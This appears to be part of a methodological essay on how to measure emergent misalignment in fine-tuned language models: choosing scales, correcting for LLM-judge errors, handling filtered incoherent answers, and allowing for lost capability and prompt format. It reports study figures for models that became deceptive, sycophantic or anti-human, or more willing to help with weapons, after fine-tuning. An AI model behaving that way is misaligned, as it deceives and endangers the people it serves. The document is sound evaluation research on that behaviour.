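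A difference between two models' changes can be real even if another scale would remove it. Gemma-4-31B rose by 12.3 points and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.2. Because Gemma-4-31B's rate was higher both before and after, some scale would make the two changes equal, but it would have to treat Qwen3.8-27B's move from 62.3% to 62.5% as enormous, and there is no reason to do that.

Comparing two datasets on a single starting model is easier. Both runs start from the same rate, so the dataset that raised the rate more in points also raised it more on any other scale. When a study averages over several starting models, the scales can rank the datasets differently, because they give different weight to models with different starting rates.

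Two models that both score zero before training may have different true rates. Suppose those rates are 0.01% and 1%, so that 100 answers from each could easily contain no bad ones, and that training raises them to 5% and 20%. The second model's rate rose by more percentage points, but the first had the larger shift in log-odds, 6.3 compared with 3.2. Wagenmakers and colleagues class such cases as borderline, because a non-significant difference between two groups with rates near zero is poor evidence that the groups are equal.

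Differences that rescaling can remove are common in published research. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 statistically significant interactions in the 2008 volume of a psychology journal on ageing and classed only four as safe from rescaling. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* gives the same warning about yes-or-no outcomes, which most misalignment tests record.

The parallel-change assumption, which is needed to compare change scores between model families, also depends on the scale. If harmless training would take family A from 30% to 32% and family B from 2% to 4%, the assumption holds in percentage points but not in ratios or log-odds. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, proved that it holds on every scale essentially only when the population can be split into two parts, one where treatment is as good as random and one where the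 distribution of scores without treatment stays the same over time. The assumption is safe when the alternative is no fine-tuning, because rates would stay the same, but usually not when the alternative is harmless fine-tuning.

### Measuring likelihoods when the rate is zero

If training raises the rate of bad answers from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the log-odds rise by 4.6, but 1,000 answers from each model will probably contain no bad ones. Researchers can still study answers too rare to appear in a sample this small, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They can use these probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to give a particular answer.

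*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* uses this method on its medical, financial and sports models. Each test prompt comes with one fixed aligned answer and one fixed misaligned answer. For each answer, the study calculates q, the average log-probability per token, and then

margin = q(misaligned answer) − q(aligned answer)

shift = margin after training − margin before training

On 50 prompts, the three models' average shifts were between 0.41 and 0.47, and 149 of the 150 individual shifts were positive. On ten other prompts, the averages were about 0.29, which means that the misaligned answer became about 1.34 times as likely per token, relative to the aligned one. Over a 100-token answer this compounds to a factor of trillions, so even a small effect of training on word choice can show up clearly.

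But the shift is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves. On nine further prompts, the three fine-tuned models had average margins of −0.009, 0.013 and −0.022, meaning almost no preference between the two fixed answers. When the models wrote their own answers to those prompts, between 39% and 51% were misaligned. The margin compares only the two fixed answers, but the rate depends on the combined probability of every answer the model might write, so a model can prefer the fixed aligned answer and still be likely to write a different answer that is misaligned.

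The choice of fixed answers also matters. The medical model wrote both answers in every pair, so a model trained on similar data might assign them higher probability partly because of their style.

Within a model, the margin did move in the same direction as behaviour. Restoring three internal components to their original outputs lowered the margin by 0.06 for the medical model, 0.12 for the financial one and 0.10 for the sports one. Restoring a set of five in each model lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 16, 38 and 31 percentage points respectively. Both measures fell most for the financial model and least for the medical one. This supports using likelihood shifts to investigate mechanisms or to decide which rare behaviours to sample more, but estimating how often a model misbehaves still requires looking at its own answers.

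### Choosing a scale

Estimates of harm should use percentage points, because a rise of 10 points adds the same number of bad answers whether the model started at 2% or 50%. Ratios can hide differences in absolute numbers. Colnet and colleagues discuss data on blood-pressure drugs in which treatment multiplied the risk of a stroke by 0.6 for patients at both mild and moderate risk. But doctors had to treat 167 patients at mild risk to prevent one stroke, compared with 13 at moderate risk.

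A claim about mechanism, such as "safety training makes this family harder to corrupt", should be tested on the scale that matches the mechanism. A researcher who thinks training spoils a fixed share of good answers should use the headroom share, and one who thinks it pushes an underlying tendency should use log-odds. If the result reverses on the other scale, the data support the claim only as far as there are independent reasons to believe in the mechanism. This problem is smaller when the models start at similar rates, and it doesn't arise when one model overtakes the other.

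The headroom share is a reasonable way to compare behaviours when most rates rise, provided the starting rates and the changes in points appear next to it, as they do in EMERGE. If many rates fall, the version that divides falls by the starting rate is better. No scale accounts for how serious each behaviour is. Help with weapons of mass destruction had the smallest average shift of the eight behaviours, both in points and as a share of headroom, but a rise of a few points there could matter more than a much larger rise in flattery.

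## Scoring errors that subtraction removes and those it leaves

All of these scales use rates that a judge measured, and judges make mistakes. Subtracting the starting rate cancels some of them. Others make a change look smaller than it was, and some can make a rise look like a fall.

### When the judge makes the same errors before and after training

Suppose a share T of a model's answers are really bad. The judge wrongly marks a share f of the good answers as bad (its false-positive rate) and overlooks a share m of the bad ones (its miss rate). The measured rate therefore consists of T(1 − m) from bad answers and (1 − T)f from good ones, which adds up to

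measured rate = f + (1 − f − m)T

If f and m are the same before and after training, subtraction removes f:

measured change = (1 − f − m) × true change

For example, suppose the judge's false positive rate f is 10%, its miss rate m is 20%, and training raises the true rate of bad answers from 10% to 30%. The judge measures 17% before and 31% after, a rise of 14 points instead of 20, which is 30% too small. The level after training is only one point too high, because the judge's seven false positives per hundred answers nearly cancel the six bad answers it misses.

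If another model's true rate rose by 10 points, the same judge would measure a rise of 7, so the order and ratio of the two changes stay the same. The judge's errors do distort headroom shares. The first model's true share is 20/90, or 0.22, but its measured share is 14/83, or 0.17. A model whose true rate rose from 70% to about 77% would have the same true share but a measured share of 0.11. This judge can never measure a rate above 80%, so dividing by the distance to 100% overstates how much further the measured rate could have risen.

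The wording of the judge's instructions can raise f. The usual prompt for scoring alignment tells the judge that the researcher is worried the model might be harmful, and Gupta and colleagues warn that such leading phrases may add to a judge's biases. If the phrase adds the same number of false positives before and after training, subtracting the baseline removes them from the change, but they still inflate the absolute rate.

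If the judge does better than guessing, the measured rate is at least f, so a very low starting rate means that f was also very low before training. GPT-4o's rate was 0% on the eight standard questions, so the judge made almost no false positives on those answers. We can't infer m from this rate, or f once training has changed the answers.

Researchers who know f and m can solve the equation for T:

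true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models, using a set of human-labelled answers to estimate the two error rates. To correct a change from baseline, the researcher only has to divide it by 1 − f − m, which turns the 14 points back into 20. But dividing also magnifies chance errors. If f is 40% and m is 50%, the divisor is 0.1, and a chance error of 1 point becomes 10.

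### When fine-tuning changes the judge's errors

Fine-tuning often changes how a model writes, and style can affect a judge's verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 answers, half of which human annotators had labelled harmful, and on versions of those answers that another language model had rewritten as stories. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed completely with the original labels, but the miss rate of the judge from the HarmBench benchmark rose from 12% to 36%, and its false-positive rate fell from 22% to 14%.

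Suppose fine-tuning on fiction changes a model's style in this way but not its behaviour, so the true rate stays at 50%. The judge measures 22 + 0.66 × 50 = 55% before training and 14 + 0.50 × 50 = 39% after, an apparent improvement of 16 points. If training had also raised the true rate to 70%, the judge would measure 14 + 0.50 × 70 = 49% afterward, so a real rise of 20 points would appear as a fall of 6.

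With the subscripts 0 for before and 1 for after, the general formula is

measured change = (1 − f₁ − m₁)(T₁ − T₀) + (f₁ − f₀)(1 − T₀) − (m₁ − m₀)T₀

The first term is the true change, shrunk as before, and the other two come from the judge. When a model starts with few bad answers, the change in f matters most. If the true rate stays at 2% while f rises from 1% to 6%, the measured rate goes up by almost 5 points.

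The direction of the error depends on the judge. LLaMA Guard, another of the four, marked more of the harmless answers as harmful when they were written as stories, so its measured rate would have risen from 54% to 58%. With 50 answers of each kind, a difference that small may be due to chance. Rewriting the answers as bullet points had little effect on any of the judges.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judges' scores reversed the sign of a difference between two models in real data. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from two judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The factor 1 − f − m was 0.38 with the first judge and 0.53 with the second for Qwen's answers, but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates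 increased the error, putting Gemma an estimated 33 and 22 points behind.

That is a comparison of accuracy between two model families. A fine-tuned model usually writes more like its own starting model than like a model from another family, so the judge's errors will often differ less between the two. Researchers can check this by following Fiedler's advice to report the judge's quality for each model. In a fine-tuning study, this means having people label some answers from both the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

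Domingues and colleagues checked their two judges against 425 answers labelled by one person, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with these labels averaged 0.59 and 0.60 over the eight behaviours. It was lower for deception, at 0.44 and 0.36, and for help with weapons of mass destruction, at 0.30 for both judges, though each of these figures comes from a few dozen answers at most. The judges agreed with each other much more, at 0.80, so they probably share some errors that averaging their results cannot remove. If their error rates were the same before and after training, the true rises in deception were larger than the published ones.

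### The same answers under other judges and thresholds

The measured rate also depends on which judge researchers use and where they set the cut-off for misalignment. To see how much these choices matter, Gupta and colleagues rescored the existing answers from their two harmlessly trained models. They varied the judge, whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned, and whether the judge's score is a single number or a probability-weighted average of the possible numbers.

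| Judge and scoring rule | Unpopular tastes | Scatological data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single number, below 30 | 3.72% | 3.15% |
| GPT-4o mini, single number, 30 or below | 9.62% | 6.78% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average, either cut-off | 5.88% | 4.52% |
| GPT-5 mini, single number, below 30 | 8.02% | 5.18% |
| GPT-5 mini, single number, 30 or below | 12.87% | 7.18% |

The rate for the first model ranges from 3.7% to 12.9%, although its answers never changed. How a score of 30 is treated matters so much because judges often give round scores. For a model trained on flawed legal data, including that score raised the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%, so about 15% of the coherent answers scored exactly 30. A weighted average almost never equals the cut-off, and it gave a rate of 32.71% whether or not a score of 30 was included. Using the weighted average makes the rate more stable but not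 necessarily more accurate.

The model trained on unpopular tastes has the higher rate in every row, but its lead varies from 0.6 to 5.7 points. Comparing its rate in the first row with the other model's rate in the fourth would rank the two models in the wrong order. Gupta and colleagues recommend treating such scores as relative measures, and say that the percentages do not carry over to studies with other judges.

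Their experiment has no rates from before training, so it can't show how the same choices would affect a change from baseline. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from both before and after training. The team trained four small models on advice that is sound in its own setting, such as keeping all the data from a research project, and tested them where the same advice would be wrong, such as with the private data of an app's users. A judge scored misalignment from 0 to 100, and a score of 70 or more counted as misaligned. On the privacy questions, the misalignment rates were 0.2% to 2.4% before training and 11.9% to 31.2% after. When the team varied the cut-off from 50 to 90, the rates changed, but the pattern of before and after stayed the same for all four models and all three subjects.

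The two experiments suggest that a rate means little without its judge and cut-off, but that the direction of a large change is fairly reliable if researchers score both models by the same rule. They don't show that the size of a change is reliable. If training moved every answer's alignment score from 90 to 40, the rate would not change with a cut-off of 30 but would change by 100 percentage points with a cut-off of 50. Bakman and colleagues also varied only the cut-off in this check. If their judge mis-scored answers in a new style, it might have done so at every cut-off.

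EMERGE provides some evidence about the size of the errors that subtraction leaves. Domingues and colleagues recalculated the shifts with 15 combinations of cut-offs for coherence and misalignment. In the ranking of eight models, only four closely spaced ones in the middle changed places. For every model except Qwen3.8-27B, whose shift was almost zero, the standard deviation of the average shift across the 15 combinations was between 3% and 12% of its mean. The ranking was also the same with either judge.

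### Answers dropped before scoring

Training can change which answers researchers exclude as incoherent or as refusals. The rates before and after then cover different sets of answers.

Suppose a starting model gives 100 coherent answers, of which 10 are bad. After training, 30 of the good answers become incoherent and nothing else changes. The share of coherent answers that are bad rises from 10% to 14% (10/70), although the number of bad answers is the same. Refusals can have the opposite effect. A model that refuses 50 of 100 prompts and lies on 20 of the others has a deception rate of 40% among the prompts it answers. If training makes it answer the other 50 honestly instead of refusing, the rate falls to 20%, although the model still lies on 20 prompts.

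Coherence fell in all eight of EMERGE's models, by up to 26.5 points on average for Qwen3-8B and 23 for Ministral-3-14B. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.3 points. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that a large fall in coherence leaves a "smaller and possibly skewed subset" of answers. To check whether this accounted for their results, they recalculated every shift using only prompts with scored answers from both the starting model and the fine-tuned one. Across 752 combinations of model, dataset and behaviour, the new shifts correlated at 1.00 with the originals.

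The check rules out one problem, that the two rates might cover different prompts. But each model answered each prompt ten times, and the filter removes individual answers. Suppose the starting model gives eight good answers and two bad ones to a prompt, and training makes four of the good ones incoherent. The prompt stays in the common set because it still has scored answers from both models, but its rate of bad answers rises from 20% (2 of 10) to 33% (2 of 6). A correlation of 1.00 could also occur if filtering had inflated all the shifts by the same proportion.

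Qwen3-8B's deception rate rose from 56% to about 74% of the answers that passed the filters. If we ignore refusals and assume that nearly all of the starting model's answers were coherent, and that coherence fell as much on the deception prompts as it did overall, then deceptive answers went from about 56 to about 55 in every 100 answers, coherent or not. The rise in the rate could then reflect a loss of coherent honest answers, though a model that became both more deceptive and less coherent would produce the same figures. For Gemma-3-12B, whose coherence fell by 14 points, the same rough calculation still gives a large rise, from 40 to about 65 in every 100.

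Reporting bad, good and excluded answers as shares of all the model's answers would let readers see this. For the two models that Gupta and colleagues trained on harmless data, the weighted-average rates of 5.9% and 4.5% fall to 4.5% and 3.9% as shares of all 1,200 answers. More than half of the gap between the original rates therefore comes from the first model giving more incoherent answers.

### Lost capability

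EMERGE's judges score hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination by checking answers against a reference, so lost knowledge could also explain a rise in any of these four rates.

To test the rival explanation, Domingues and colleagues compared each shift with the change in a model's average score on the benchmark's tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. The correlations were −0.27 for hallucination, −0.16 for deception, −0.07 for sycophancy and −0.04 for discrimination. The negative signs mean that models that lost more capability tended to shift more, as the rival explanation predicts, but even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The matched controls also differed in capability from the models trained on flawed data by an average of only 1.5 points, and on the whole the controls' misbehaviour did not rise.

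This is good evidence that lost capability doesn't explain most of the shifts, but weaker evidence about any particular shift. The capability tests used samples of questions, and noise in those scores pulls the correlations towards zero. Averaging three tests can also hide a loss in one of them. For example, training on incorrect legal advice lowered the science score by 10.6 points on average but the instruction-following score by only 0.3.

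The science score may have fallen because a model that learned to give wrong advice about law also started to give wrong answers about science, although it can still produce the right ones. In that case the lower score is part of the misbehaviour rather than a loss of capability, and adjusting for it would remove some of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

The benchmark flags a result as possibly confounded when capability falls by more than five points and misalignment rises. On average, only Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B lost that much capability, with Gemma-3-4B losing 5.85 points. The other models stayed within 1.7 points of their starting scores. Ministral had the largest shift, but Gemma-3-4B shifted less than Llama-3.3-70B, which lost only 1.7 points. Ministral's anti-human answers also rose from 0% to 46%, which is hard to attribute to forgotten facts. The flag is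 a useful warning, but it can't show how much of a shift comes from lost capability and how much from misbehaviour. A more direct test would ask the same factual questions in a neutral form before and after fine-tuning, then look for deception only on facts the model knew both times.

### Prompt format

Comparisons that involve a pretrained model have a further problem, because the model may need a different kind of prompt. In an April 2025 talk about the work of Betley and colleagues, team member Owain Evans said that pretrained models fine-tuned on insecure code always answered ordinary questions with more code. The team got usable answers by putting the question into a prompt that looked like the coding tasks in the training data.

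Evans reported that all the models were more misaligned when questions looked like coding tasks. Comparing a pretrained model in that format with a chat model in the ordinary one would therefore mix the effect of the format with the difference between the models. Suppose a chat model gives bad answers to 20% of ordinary questions and 35% of questions in the coding format, while the pretrained model gives bad answers to 45% of questions in the coding format. The models would seem to differ by 25 points, but 15 of those points come from the format.

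When the team tested both kinds of model in the same format, the pretrained ones were still more misaligned than the instruction-tuned ones, so format did not fully explain the gap. A shared format can still bias the comparison, because only the instruction-tuned models have learned to answer in a chat format, and a coding prompt may affect the two kinds by different amounts. If both models can answer in more than one format, researchers should report the results for each format separately. If the pretrained model can answer in only one, the comparison holds only for that format.

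The ordinary format can also distort a rate because the filter excludes some answers. Gupta and colleagues used an alignment prompt that instructs the judge to reply "CODE" instead of giving a score when an answer is unrelated Python code. If a pretrained model answered nine questions in ten with such code, its misalignment rate would be based on the remaining tenth.

Comparing a starting model with its own fine-tuned version avoids most of this, since both can usually answer the same prompts in the same format. The size of the change still depends on the format. Evans said that the models trained on insecure code misbehaved more when a prompt resembled their training data, so a study that used only coding prompts would find a higher rate of misbehaviour after training than one that used only ordinary questions. Subtracting the starting model's rate in the same format removes the misbehaviour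 that the format adds to both models, but not the extra misbehaviour that appears in that format only after training.
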